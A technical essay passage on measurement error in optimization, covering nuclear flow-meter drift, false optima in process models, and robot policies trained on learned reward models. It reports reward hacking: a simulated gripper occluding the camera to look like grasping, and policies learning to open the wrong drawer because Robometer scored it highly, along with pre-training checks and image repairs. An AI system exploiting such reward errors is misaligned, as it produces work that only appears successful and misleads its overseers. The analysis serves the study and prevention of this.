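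To test whether optimization adds to the harm, one would need to give two identical plants the same drift, keeping one at a fixed setpoint while the other kept adjusting its setpoint to increase profit. Suppose a flow reading drifts to 2.4% below the true value. In a plant held at a calculated power of 97% of its licensed limit, true power would rise to 99.4% of the limit. In a plant whose optimizer had chosen 100%, it would rise to 102.5%. The drift raises true power by almost the same amount in both plants, but only the second exceeds the limit, because its optimizer had left no safety margin.

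Such a test would also have to compare the size of the sensor error in the two plants. If the error grows by 0.12 points for each 1% of power, as the uprate figures for Byron 1 suggest, the plant running 3% higher would have an error about 0.4 points larger. Most of the additional harm would come from running closer to the limit. An optimizer could find larger errors if it could also change valves, coolant temperature or the heater bypass, because these might affect the flow reading in untested ways.

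Byron's staff made some of these changes, but slowly and with a chance to object. A learned controller rewarded for electrical output, with calculated power as its only limit, would have the same incentive to use a low flow reading. It would also have no incentive to reduce power when steam pressures and pump flows were inconsistent with that reading, unless its designers had included the inconsistency in its limits or its reward. Automation could remove the delay between corrections. The ultrasonic meter has an automatic mode that continually sends updated corrections to the plant computer, so an optimizer connected to it could raise power as soon as interference lowered the reading.

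## Does passing validation make a model safe to optimize?

Byron exceeded its licensed power because a flow meter read low. An optimizer that relies on a wrong model can also harm a plant whose instruments are all accurate. Engineers usually guard against this by validating the model. In Bastani and colleagues' example, a straight line fitted its data well and still led the optimizer to the worst possible setting, but only because the true outcome dropped suddenly at the end of the range. Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026) tested validation on a smoother, more realistic problem, a simulated chemical plant whose best operating point they knew, in *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*.

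### A simulated plant with one best operating point

The plant makes vinyl acetate from ethylene, acetic acid and oxygen, while a side reaction burns some of the ethylene to carbon dioxide and water. An optimizer chooses the three feed rates, the reactor temperature and the share of unused gas to recycle. High feed rates leave less time for the reaction, and low ones reduce output. Recycling more gas improves the yield but uses energy. Searches from many starting points found only one optimum, where profit was 7.4% of revenue.

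Dake and colleagues built two kinds of model. The hybrid model keeps the known mass balances and gas law, and uses neural networks only for the rates of the two reactions. The black-box model uses a neural network for everything that happens in the reactor, and nothing forces it to conserve each substance. They generated data by applying 200 random inputs to the simulated plant, and held out 30% of it for validation. In each of six cases, they trained 20 versions of the model, each starting from different random weights. The table gives the average validation error as a percentage of the mean concentration.

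| Model | Training data | Validation error |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | Reaction rates | 0.7% |
| Hybrid, starting from the rate-trained networks | Concentrations | 1.5% |
| Hybrid | Concentrations | 2.2% |
| Hybrid | Concentrations with 1% noise | 2.2% |
| Black-box | Concentrations | 4.8% |
| Black-box | Concentrations with 1% noise | 4.8% |

The predictions followed the validation data closely, and the 20 versions agreed so well that the spread between the hybrid models was barely visible on a graph. An engineer would have had no obvious reason to reject any of them.

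Dake and colleagues next optimized every version from three starting points and tried the recommended settings on the simulated plant. The networks trained on reaction rates led to the true optimum. They called the other five cases "useless for RTO" (real-time optimization). At worst, settings from the hybrid models lost about 30% of the best possible profit, and those from the black-box models lost more than 50%. Noise cannot be the main cause, because three of the five failed cases had noise-free data.

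The worst cases don't show how large a typical loss was, and the study plots the distribution of losses without giving averages. It also reports many false optima, which are peaks in predicted profit that the real plant does not have, but it does not count them. The losses also look larger as a share of profit because the profit margin is thin, so 30% of profit is only 2.2% of revenue.

Dake and colleagues suggest that an owner might earn more without real-time optimization, but a plant already losing 40% would still gain from it.

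### How a close fit can hide a false optimum

The hybrid models predicted concentrations well but reaction rates much less well. For example, if 100 units of ethylene enter a reactor and 90 leave, 10 have reacted. A model that predicts 90.9 units leaving is wrong by 1% about the outlet but by 9% about the amount that reacted. The error in profit can be even larger. With a 7.4% profit margin, a model that predicts 1% too much product overstates profit by about 13.5% if costs stay the same.

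An optimizer also depends on slopes, which a test of fit does not measure. Let *d* be the distance of a setting from its best value, between −1 and 1, and let the true profit be 100 − 10d². Suppose a model predicts

100 − 10d² + 0.5 sin(20d)

The model's error never exceeds 0.5. If the test data cover the range evenly, the model scores 0.986 on King's performance index, well above the 0.9 that King might ask for. But the slope of the error can reach 10, which is more than the true slope anywhere within 0.5 of the optimum, so the model has four peaks, at *d* = −0.48, −0.21, 0.07 and 0.35. An optimizer that climbs to the nearest peak could stop at any of them. At −0.48 the plant would lose 2.3, nearly five times the model's largest error.

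The highest of these peaks is at 0.07, where the plant loses only 0.05, so trying more starting points would almost solve the problem in this example. The losses in the vinyl acetate plant also varied with the starting point, which suggests some searches got stuck on lower peaks. Dake and colleagues do not report how much profit a plant would lose by running several searches and keeping the result with the highest predicted profit. Choosing the result this way would avoid the lower peaks, but it would also favour any peak whose height the model overestimates, as expected under the selection view.

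The fit was somewhat informative. The successful case had the smallest validation error, and the black-box models had the largest errors and the largest losses. But it is hard to know how small an error is small enough. An error of 1.5% looks excellent, and an engineer would have nothing better to compare it with, since plants can rarely measure reaction rates directly.

### Ruling out poor data and extrapolation

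The models might have failed because the data held too little information. To check this, Dake and colleagues ran a control experiment with a model that had the correct equations for both reaction rates but left nine constants unknown. They fitted it to about 0.25% of the data, starting far from the constants' true values. The resulting settings lost less than 0.001% of profit without noise, 0.019% with 0.1% noise, and 1.28% with 1% noise.

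In the noisiest fit, three of the exponents in the rate equations came out about 7% too low, yet optimizing with the model still led close to the optimum. A hybrid model trained with the same level of noise lost up to about 30%. Having the correct form of the equations evidently helped more than being able to fit any curve. Few plants have that advantage, because engineers seldom know the exact form of the reaction rates.

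Extrapolation did not cause the failures either. The training data covered temperatures from 111°C to 197°C, and feed rates and gas recycling from 30% below to 30% above their best values. The optimizer had to stay within the same limits, so a rule keeping it inside the range of the data would have changed nothing. The inputs left gaps within that range, since even a grid with three values for each of the six variables needs 729 combinations and the training data had only 140. But the same inputs were enough for the networks trained on reaction rates, and a real plant would seldom allow such large deliberate changes to these variables.

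The losses were worse with the black-box models, which lack the equations built into the hybrid models. This is evidence that the hybrid models' losses did not come from those equations being too rigid.

### The effect of the training algorithm

In one of the failed cases, Dake and colleagues started with networks that had been trained on reaction rates and already led to the true optimum. They continued training these networks on noise-free concentrations. For the first 250 passes through the data, they used Adam, a standard algorithm that adjusts the weights after each batch. They then switched to L-BFGS, which uses all the data at once and checks each step before taking it, for another 250.

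Adam moved the networks away from their starting point, and L-BFGS only partly corrected this. The retrained models only occasionally led to near-zero losses. Smaller steps reduced the movement, but according to the study, this only preserves an optimum that someone has supplied.

This is good evidence that the choice of training algorithm can make a model unusable for optimization. It is weaker evidence that a model can fit its data perfectly and still have a false optimum, because the networks also fitted their training data less well at the end than at the start. A better algorithm might have improved both the fit and the profit.

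### Model adequacy

The idea that optimization needs a different test from prediction is more than thirty years old. Forbes, Marlin and MacGregor (1994) proposed ways to check whether a model-based optimizer's optimum can be in the same place as the real process's optimum, a property they called point-wise model adequacy. They tried the checks on two simplified models of a standard reactor problem.

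Traditional real-time optimization keeps refitting the model, and del Rio Chanona and colleagues call a model adequate for this method if its optimum matches the plant's for at least one set of parameter values. The predicted profit must have zero slope at the plant's best setting and curve downwards on either side, but its value can be wrong. In the earlier example, a model that predicted 60 − 3d² would understate the best profit by 40% but still lead the optimizer to the right setting. The rippled model is never wrong by more than 0.5, but none of its peaks is at the plant's best setting.

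Even when suitable parameters exist, refitting may not find them, because the best fit can have the wrong slopes. Mandur and Budman (2015) explain in *Simultaneous model identification and optimization in presence of model-plant mismatch* that if a model has the wrong form, its best-fitting parameters change between operating points to compensate. In the worst case, a predicted slope has the opposite sign to the real one, and the next setting is worse than the last.

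Adequacy is also hard to check before using a model, because the check requires knowing the plant's true optimum. Dake and colleagues propose that vendors first show their method can recover the optimum of a simulated benchmark such as the vinyl acetate plant. This test would expose unreliable methods, but a method that passed could still produce a bad model of a different plant.

### Correcting the model with measured slopes

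Modifier adaptation, which the selection view introduced as a way to correct slopes, makes adequacy much easier to achieve. After the plant has run at a setting uₖ, engineers replace the model's predicted profit P(u) with

P(u) + λ(u − uₖ), where λ = (measured slope at uₖ) − (predicted slope at uₖ)

They optimize the corrected model, move the plant part of the way to the new setting, and repeat. If the settings stop changing, the corrected model's slope is zero, and the plant's slope is also zero if the measurements are right.

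The model's own slope therefore no longer matters, but its curvature does. If the predicted profit curves upwards at the plant's true optimum, the corrected model has a valley there instead of a peak, and the optimizer moves away. The rippled model curves upwards at 47% of its settings, so the method would work or fail depending on where the true optimum lies. One of the hybrid vinyl acetate models had an optimum in a region close to a saddle, which curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Dake and colleagues expect modifier adaptation to fail there.

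Engineers can avoid this problem by using a simpler model that curves the right way everywhere. Marchetti and colleagues noted in their 2016 review that such a model is guaranteed to be adequate even if nobody knows where the optimum is. However, it may predict the plant's behaviour badly, which matters if operators rely on it for other purposes.

Physical experiments support the claim that a crude model can be enough. *Modifier Adaptation as a Feedback Control Scheme* (Marchetti, de Avila Ferreira and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2.5-square-metre power-generating kite flown on a 35-metre line. The optimizer adjusted the height and curvature of the kite's figure-of-eight path to increase the pull on the line. The model was too simple to optimize the path by itself, but when the optimizer also used measured slopes, the average pull rose from about 80 to 135 kilograms during a half-hour flight.

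Another test used a commercial fuel cell with a maximum output of 1.5 kilowatts. Its best operating point lay where four limits met, so the optimizer only had to correct the predicted values of the limits, without needing measured slopes. At an output of 1 kilowatt, efficiency rose from about 55% to 64% in two hours. Both tests were short, and neither examined the effect of sensor drift over months.

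Measuring the slopes takes time. In *From Real-Time Optimization Techniques to an Autopilot for Steady-State Processes* (Papasavvas, 2021), the basic method needs at least one more experiment than there are settings. The vinyl acetate plant would need six experiments for each correction. If the plant took four hours to settle after each change, the last reading would come 20 hours after the first. The kite needed slopes for only two settings because a preliminary analysis had identified the ones that mattered most.

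Each move also directly tests the model. The 2016 review describes a version of the method that divides the actual improvement by the predicted one and returns to the old setting if the ratio is too low. If the plant in the rippled example starts at its true optimum, the model predicts that moving to 0.07 will gain 0.44, but the move actually loses 0.05. One trial would reveal the mistake if the profit measurement were accurate enough, although thousands of records of ordinary operation might never reveal it.

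### What a biased sensor does to the measured slope

Marchetti and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs accurate measurements instead of an accurate model. Research on real-time optimization has paid more attention to random noise than to bias. Papasavvas, for example, assumes that measurement errors average out to zero. Richmond (2007) proposed studying how much profit is lost to biased measurements, and observed that earlier research had not explored this thoroughly.

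Engineers measure a slope by subtracting readings taken at different settings, so a constant error in measured profit cancels, but an error that changes with the setting misleads the optimizer. Modifier adaptation does not remove even a constant error in a reading that is compared with a limit, because engineers correct the model's prediction to match the biased reading.

Sensors usually measure flows and temperatures, and the optimizer calculates profit from them. If a product meter reads 1% high at every flow, it changes the slope of the calculated profit as much as a selling price 1% too high would. The optimizer would then spend too much on making extra product. A trial move would not expose the error, since the same meter would overstate the gain.

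Drift causes a different problem, because the readings come from different times. Suppose each test moves one setting by *h*, the error in profit rises by *r* an hour, the plant takes *T* hours to settle, and engineers compare each test with a single reading at the start. The slope for the *j*th setting is then wrong by

jrT / h

With *r* = 0.001, *T* = 4 and *h* = 0.1, the error is 0.04 for the first setting and 0.2 for the fifth. If the curvature at the optimum is 2, the fifth setting ends up 0.1 from its best value. Larger test moves reduce this error, but they disturb the plant more and give a less accurate slope if profit is strongly curved.

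Engineers could cancel steady drift by returning to the original setting after each test and comparing the test reading with the average of the readings before and after it. Testing five settings would then take eleven experiments instead of six. This method would not remove an error that appears whenever the setting changes and disappears when the original setting is restored.

The method also relies on knowing the settings accurately. In the fuel-cell experiment, Marchetti and colleagues treated the fuel and air flows as perfectly known, so the optimizer did not correct limits calculated from them. One such limit allowed the cell to use at most 80% of its fuel. If the meter controlling the methane supply had read 5% high, the cell would have been using 84% of its fuel when the calculated figure was 80%.

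## Do robots exploit the cameras and models that score them?

At Byron, people acted on a false reading, and nobody could replay their decisions with a correct one. Robot researchers can make that comparison by training one policy on the measured score and another on the true result, as the REALab experiments did. The measured score usually comes from a camera and a reward model, a learned model that scores behaviour. The camera may fail to capture what happened, or the reward model may score a clear image incorrectly.

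### An evolved radio and a simulated grasp

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve a 25 kHz electronic oscillator from ten transistors joined by programmable switches. An evolutionary algorithm set up each candidate circuit in hardware, scored its output, and bred new circuits from the best ones. Transistors joined at random almost never oscillate, so the score also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise.

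Ten of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator. Some circuits scored well without oscillating stably, and an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal whose frequency changed rapidly. They had apparently picked up radio waves from nearby computers, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. Each test lasted 2 milliseconds, and the radio signal was steady enough over that time to earn a good score. The signal was real, but the sample was too brief to show that the circuit was an oscillator. In earlier experiments, some circuits used the oscilloscope as a path to ground and stopped working when someone unplugged it.

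The other early case involved a camera. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared pairs of short video clips and chose the one closer to the goal. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and a policy trained on its scores. One simulated robot, which was supposed to grasp objects, learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The image was accurate, but a single view hid the gap between them. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

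### Reward models on physical robots

Newer reward models need no human judge during training. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) adapted a general vision-language model using more than a million recorded attempts from 21 kinds of robot. Robometer takes an instruction and a few video frames, and estimates the task's progress and the probability that it has succeeded. Liang and colleagues also trained it to choose the better of two attempts, which let them use failures that nobody had scored. Some pairs included an attempt at a different task, or a success with part of the video reversed.

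In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) built a model that scores a robot's whole attempt at a task from 1 to 5. Most robot recordings show successes, so they created examples of failure by cutting videos short or changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is changed to cleaning the pot.

Lee and colleagues then trained a physical WidowX arm on two tasks and measured each success rate over 20 trials. When a person supplied the rewards, success rose from 5% to 75% at moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 90% at opening a drawer. With rewards from RoboReward, success reached 50% and 80%, and with Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, only 10% and 45%. The lower success with the two models is not by itself evidence that the arm exploited their errors, because random errors in a reward also slow learning.

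Liang and colleagues found more direct evidence on a physical Franka arm that had to move a bowl from a dish rack to a table. Up to 45 minutes of training raised its success rate from 20% to 85% with the reward model Robometer, but only to 55% with another, RoboReward. They attribute the gap to RoboReward frequently giving its top score to unrelated actions, such as picking up the wrong object. Those scores ended attempts early and reinforced the mistake. With 20 trials for each reward model, a gap this large would appear about 8% of the time even if the two were equally good. The gap was wider on a two-stage task, where the success rate was 70% with Robometer and 20% with RoboReward.

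### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) counted mistakes of this kind. In their main experiment, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The drawer above is already partly open. If the arm fails the task but pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the attempt counts as a wrong-object failure. The reward model receives eight camera frames and the instruction, while the simulator records which drawers moved.

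The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. Each training run used 5,040 new attempts. Five runs used Robometer's estimated probability of success as the reward, and five control runs used the true opening of the middle drawer. Luo and colleagues also did three runs with RoboReward and three with the training recipe published for Robometer, which rewards progress at each step and stops once success looks likely. The table gives the average changes, in percentage points, over 512 test attempts per policy.

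| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The control runs had the same task, starting policy and training algorithm as the Robometer runs, so the reward must have caused most of the increase in wrong-object failures. The policies trained on Robometer also ended about as far from the starting policy as the controls did, so a larger overall change in behaviour can't have been the cause.

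The rise in success makes Robometer look better than it was. Three more runs with each reward brought the total to eight. Over all eight, success rose by 10.0 points with Robometer, but about half of this came from attempts that opened both drawers. Successes that left the upper drawer alone rose by 4.8 points with Robometer, compared with 10.8 points for the controls.

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies, without further training, on a physical Franka arm with a cabinet matching the simulated one. In 120 trials of each kind, the starting policy had wrong-object failures 8.3% of the time, the Robometer policies 24.2% and the control policies 10.0%. The Robometer policies' rate was 14.2 percentage points higher than the control policies', with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The learned behaviour therefore carried over to a real arm, though the policies had learned it from simulated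 images.

Success on the physical arm also rose, from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the control reward. Robometer training added 8 successes and 19 wrong-object failures in 120 trials. Assuming other failures do no harm, the training made the robot less useful if opening the wrong drawer does more than 0.42 times as much harm as a success does good.

### Why training increases the error

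A standard model of this kind of training maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. If the starting policy produces an attempt τ with probability π₀(τ), and the attempt earns reward r(τ), the best policy produces it with a probability proportional to

π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β)

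A small β means strong optimization. Suppose all attempts with the same outcome earn the same reward, and the rewards and starting shares are as follows.

| Outcome | Reward | Starting share | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.65 | 20% | 35% | 68% | 94% |
| Wrong-object failure | 0.60 | 15% | 24% | 31% | 6% |
| Other failure | 0.15 | 65% | 42% | 1% | 0% |

The average reward starts at 0.32. Successes and wrong-object failures both score above that, so both become more common as other failures become rarer. Although successes always have the highest reward, wrong-object failures double at first and decline only when other failures have almost gone and successes are the main alternative.

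If the reward model scored wrong-object failures at 0.70 instead, success would still rise at first, to 33% at β = 0.5. It would then fall to 10% at β = 0.02, and wrong-object failures would make up the other 90%. An engineer who stopped training early would see rising success in both cases.

Results from a second starting policy fit this account. Luo and colleagues compared 2,560 pairs of attempts before and after training on Robometer. Of the attempts that were neither successes nor wrong-object failures before training, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

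In a separate set of experiments, they froze the policy and let training choose only among 24 fixed noise sequences that steer its movements. In one drawer run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. In another, successes fell from 10 to 4 and wrong-object failures rose from 14 to 53. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in only 11 of the 29 settings tested, which covered both tasks, two reward models and two training algorithms.

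The formula's predictions correlated at 0.89 with the measured changes in wrong-object failures in the 26 settings where it applied. It is less accurate when training can alter the whole policy, because the policy can then learn new behaviour. For the first drawer experiment, it predicted a rise of 7.2 points, but the average rise over eight runs was 10.2.

The selection view fits this robot's behavior. Robometer's errors existed before training, and pulling the wrong drawer did not alter the camera or the reward model. Training made attempts that benefited from those errors more common.

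### Why the usual checks passed

Engineers usually check whether a reward model can tell successes from failures. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. On the starting policy's attempts at the drawer task, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 against all failures but only 0.539 against wrong-object failures.

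The overall figure is an average weighted by the number of failures of each type. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, for which the AUROC was 0.914. The weighted average is

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. Most failures were easy to recognize because the robot had achieved very little, so the overall AUROC obscured how well Robometer handled the difficult cases.

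Luo and colleagues looked for the source of Robometer's errors by changing the instruction and scoring the same images again. With "pick up the cup", the average scores fell below 0.02. With "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, higher than the 0.60 for attempts that opened the top one. Robometer's scores evidently depended on the kind of task but not on which drawer the instruction named. RoboReward made the same error.

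Lee and colleagues had reported that a reward model's accuracy on held-out recordings predicts training results well. Across several versions of the model and three simulated tasks, accuracy correlated at 0.83 with the trained policy's success. Their result is compatible with *CriticHack*. Success rose there too, but the remaining failures became more harmful, which a success rate does not measure.

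*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour and explains why average accuracy is a weak safeguard. Errors tend to average out when engineers use a score to filter existing recordings, but one rare type of error can spoil a policy trained on the score. The survey, whose literature search ended in July 2026, describes research on this problem in robotics as "largely undeveloped". It proposes a test that would also score the policy with a panel of models that were not used to train it.

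### A prediction made before training

Given this mechanism, engineers can check before training whether wrong-object failures are likely to increase. They run the starting policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score all the attempts with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training should make them more common. On the drawer task, wrong-object failures could replace any other attempt. They scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.32 for all attempts, so they should increase with training.

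Luo and colleagues tested the check on a simulated task where a robot must put a bright red cube on a wooden block. The decoy was a second cube, usually of nearly the same red but sometimes blue. The starting policy chose mainly by position and tended to pick the same place even after the cubes were swapped. The robot therefore stacked the decoy instead of the target, so the relevant comparison was between the scores for those two outcomes.

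Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from the second of the two positions. When the near-red decoy was in that position, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55, so the check predicted that training on these scores would increase wrong stacks. They rose from 20% to 69%. Training on true success instead eliminated them.

When the researchers put the target in the second position, the check predicted no increase, and training on Robometer cut wrong stacks from 18% to zero. The result was the same in a third arrangement, with the target in the first position and a mix of near-red and blue decoys. Success reached 88% and 84% in these two arrangements. Robometer's bias toward one position therefore helped or harmed the robot depending on where the target was, so testing only the favourable arrangement would have made the reward model look reliable.

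The check was correct in all nine studies that trained the whole policy, and seven of those results were predicted in advance. It took 120 to 512 attempts, about a tenth or less of the 5,040 in a training run. If no simulator is available, a person can label that many videos by hand. In videos of the starting policy running on the physical arm, Robometer's average score was 0.59 for wrong-object failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 overall. The check would therefore have flagged the problem on real images too, although those trials included only 10 wrong-object failures.

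The check's main weakness is that it covers only the types of error that someone has already thought of and labelled. The engineers must define wrong-object failures before they can compare the scores those failures receive.

### Repairing the images

Robometer was rewarding movement of an object the instruction did not name. Luo and colleagues removed that reward by changing the images. After each simulated attempt, they put all unnamed objects back where they started, left the robot and the named objects in place, and rendered the frames again. Robometer then scored the new frames with the original instruction.

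If the robot has opened only the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer back in its starting position and the middle one still closed. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes stayed at 0.61. In three training runs with this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as in the control runs. On the stacking task, wrong stacks fell from 20% to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%.

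The policies trained this way also had fewer wrong-object failures on the physical arm, at 10.8% of trials compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies. Success was about the same, at 18.3%. This comparison is slightly weaker than the earlier one because the researchers ran these trials later instead of alternating them with the others.

Rendering the images again without moving the objects did not help. Three such runs on the stacking task ended with between 47 and 91 wrong stacks in 128 attempts. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm, also failed. The starting policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes, so the rule withheld the reward for nearly all of them. Training with this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

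The repair depends on a simulator that can put objects back exactly. It also does not help when the reward model is wrong about the object named in the instruction, for example when it scores a half-open drawer as open.

Another option is to train the scoring model on better examples. *PAKT* (2026) describes a success classifier trained on about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images per task. The negatives deliberately included near misses, such as a computer memory module only partly inserted or touching the wrong slot. Luo and colleagues recommend similar examples for general reward models, showing the right action on the wrong object.

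A classifier that is usually right can still mistake failures for successes, which is the more dangerous kind of error because training could reinforce it. *GroundedDream* (2026) trains robot policies on imagined attempts generated by a learned model, and uses a classifier to judge whether they succeed. The classifier was right about 468 of 500 test attempts, or 93.6%. Of its 32 errors, 8 were successes that it rejected and 24 were failures that it accepted, which is 11% of all the failures. The final success rates came from the simulator's own record or from trials on physical robots, so the classifier's errors could not inflate them directly.

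### Errors in the sensor itself

In *CriticHack* the reward model was at fault, since the images showed which drawer had moved. One way to tell model errors from camera errors is to show a person only the frames that the reward model received. The model made the mistake if the person can see what happened, and the camera failed to supply the information if the frames are too dark or blocked to tell. The case of the simulated gripper is closer to a camera error, because the gripper's position hid the evidence that people needed.

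There is much less evidence about errors in a robot's sensors. The clearest recent example is *From Festival Video to the Stage* (Shehata, 2026), which describes training a physical humanoid robot to perform a 43-second Japanese festival dance. The robot estimates its position from its own sensors, and the estimate drifts. Early policies corrected for the apparent error, which made the robot move sideways and sometimes fall.

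Shehata trained a new version in simulation with position errors that persisted from step to step, instead of random noise that averaged out. The policy learned to rely less on the position estimate. Its simulated reward fell from 40.3 to 35.4, and it followed the intended path less closely, but it was the first to keep dancing on the real robot without a safety rope. Only one training run included the persistent errors, but later versions started from the policy that run produced.

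This result fits the wrong-instrument view. The early policies followed a false reading but had not learned to seek one out. All training took place in simulation, so the real robot's drift could not have affected the reward.

*Legged Robots that Keep on Learning* (2021) describes a physical robot whose sensors influenced its reward during training. The robot learned to imitate reference motions, and a quarter of its reward depended on the position, orientation and velocity of its body. The software estimated velocity from motion sensors, and corrected the estimate whenever a foot touched the ground by assuming the foot was stationary. It then summed velocity over time to estimate position. The researchers found that the position estimate drifted but was accurate enough within each episode to calculate the reward.

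That judgement is about ordinary accuracy, and training could still favour movements that make the estimate worse. If a foot slips backwards while touching the ground, the software will overestimate the robot's forward speed. A real robot that was moving too slowly could then increase its reward by letting its feet slip, though the work does not report such behaviour.

Training can also lead a controller to avoid estimation errors rather than exploit them. *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator* (2022) compared walking policies in simulation and suggested that policies trained together with an estimator tend to avoid states where the estimator becomes unreliable. This makes sense if the reward is based on the robot's true motion, because a bad estimate then leads to worse walking and less reward. The incentive could reverse if the reward were based on the estimate.

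Simulation may also make sensor errors seem easier to detect than they are. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examined simulated attempts that a robot's detector had wrongly marked as successful. Readings of the robot's own motion helped to identify these failures, but the differences in velocity were only about one part in a thousand, too small for a real robot's sensors to resolve. They were detectable in the simulator because it had no noise.

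None of these physical experiments shows a robot learning to make a sensor misread. The closest evidence comes from simulations such as REALab, or from tests in which researchers programmed a sensor fault that gave extra reward. A stronger test would repeat REALab's comparison on two physical arms. One arm would learn from a camera with a known defect, such as a patch of glare that hides the object, and the other from a camera outside the glare.

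## Can a control loop detect its own sensor error?

Integral action returns a drifting reading to its setpoint, so a monitor has to detect the drift from other signals, such as the control action. But a process disturbance would change the control action in the same way, so the monitor also has to distinguish drift from disturbances.

### How feedback hides the fault

Let *u* be the control action, *G* its effect and *d* a disturbance, all measured as departures from normal. The true value is *y = Gu + d*. The sensor adds a bias *b*, so the reading is

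m = Gu + d + b

If the setpoint is zero, the action settles at *u = −(d + b)/G*. An engineer who knows *G* can calculate *m − Gu* from the plant's records, but the result is only the sum *d + b*. The table shows two ways the sum can be −0.3 when *G* = 0.5.

| Cause | Controller | Action | Reading | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reads 0.3 low | On | +0.6 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Disturbance of −0.3 | On | +0.6 | 0 | 0 |
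| Sensor reads 0.3 low | Off | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Disturbance of −0.3 | Off | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

With the controller on, both causes raise the action by 0.6, but only the bias moves the true value off target, as expected from *y = r − b*. The causes are just as hard to tell apart with the controller off, so feedback does not create the ambiguity. With feedback, the evidence appears in the action instead of the reading, so an alarm on the reading will miss it. Feedback also makes the bias harmful, since a wrong reading does not affect the process until a controller acts on it. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026) describes the same effect in a device that splits water with electric current.

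A controller's routine adjustments can hide the effect of a sensor error on its control action. Sun and Qin (2018), in *Maximizing Fault Detectability with Closed-Loop Control*, simulated a small process whose control action normally varied with a standard deviation of 1, and set an alarm for values beyond 2. A fault that shifted the average action by 2.05 escaped the alarm in nearly half the samples, because routine adjustments often brought the action back within the limit. When they switched the controller off, this variation stopped and every faulty sample set off the alarm. By their equations, though, switching it off would raise the variance of the process by 61%.

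Sconyers, Lee and colleagues warn in *Diagnosis of fault modes masked by control loops* (2013) that control loops can hide severe faults while compensating for ordinary disturbances, and they list wasted fuel among the consequences. They built a hovercraft as a test vehicle but obtained their results in simulation.

### Comparing measurements with a model

Most fault-detection methods calculate a residual, the difference between a measurement and a model's prediction of it, and raise an alarm when the residual is too large to be noise. In the example, the model predicts *Gu* and the residual is *d + b*, so the residual alone does not identify a sensor fault. Separating *d* from *b* requires either another sensor or a difference in how *d* and *b* change over time.

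Suppose a second, accurate sensor elsewhere in the process reads 0.2*u* + 0.8*d*. It can distinguish a bias of −0.3 in the first sensor from a disturbance of −0.3, because it reads 0.12 with the bias and −0.12 with the disturbance. The second sensor need not measure the same quantity as the first, as long as the disturbance affects its reading. One extra sensor is enough for only one unmeasured disturbance, and each further disturbance generally requires another sensor.

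The model also has to be accurate. If each unit of action has a true effect of 0.45 but the model uses 0.5, an action of 6 produces a residual of −0.3 even without a fault. An alarm threshold high enough to prevent this false alarm would also prevent detection of a real bias of the same size.

Timing can help because a disturbance usually takes a while to change the process, whereas a sensor can start misreading at once. Let the process follow

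y(k+1) = 0.9y(k) + 0.05u(k) + v(k)

where *v* is the disturbance at each step. A lasting change in the action still has an eventual effect of 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5. If the model predicts each reading from the previous reading and action, the residual is

v(k) + b(k+1) − 0.9b(k)

The controller's action cancels out of the residual. A sudden sensor bias of −0.3 gives a residual of −0.3 at the first step and −0.03 at every later step. A disturbance that would eventually lower the process value by 0.3 gives a residual of −0.03 at every step, so only the first residual distinguishes the bias from the disturbance.

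Slow drift never produces that revealing first step. If the bias grows by 0.001 at each step, its residuals differ by only 0.001 from those of a disturbance whose eventual effect grows at the same rate. Sensor error is even harder to detect in some processes, such as a tank whose level stays the same until liquid flows in or out. There the 0.9 becomes 1, and a constant bias leaves no residual.

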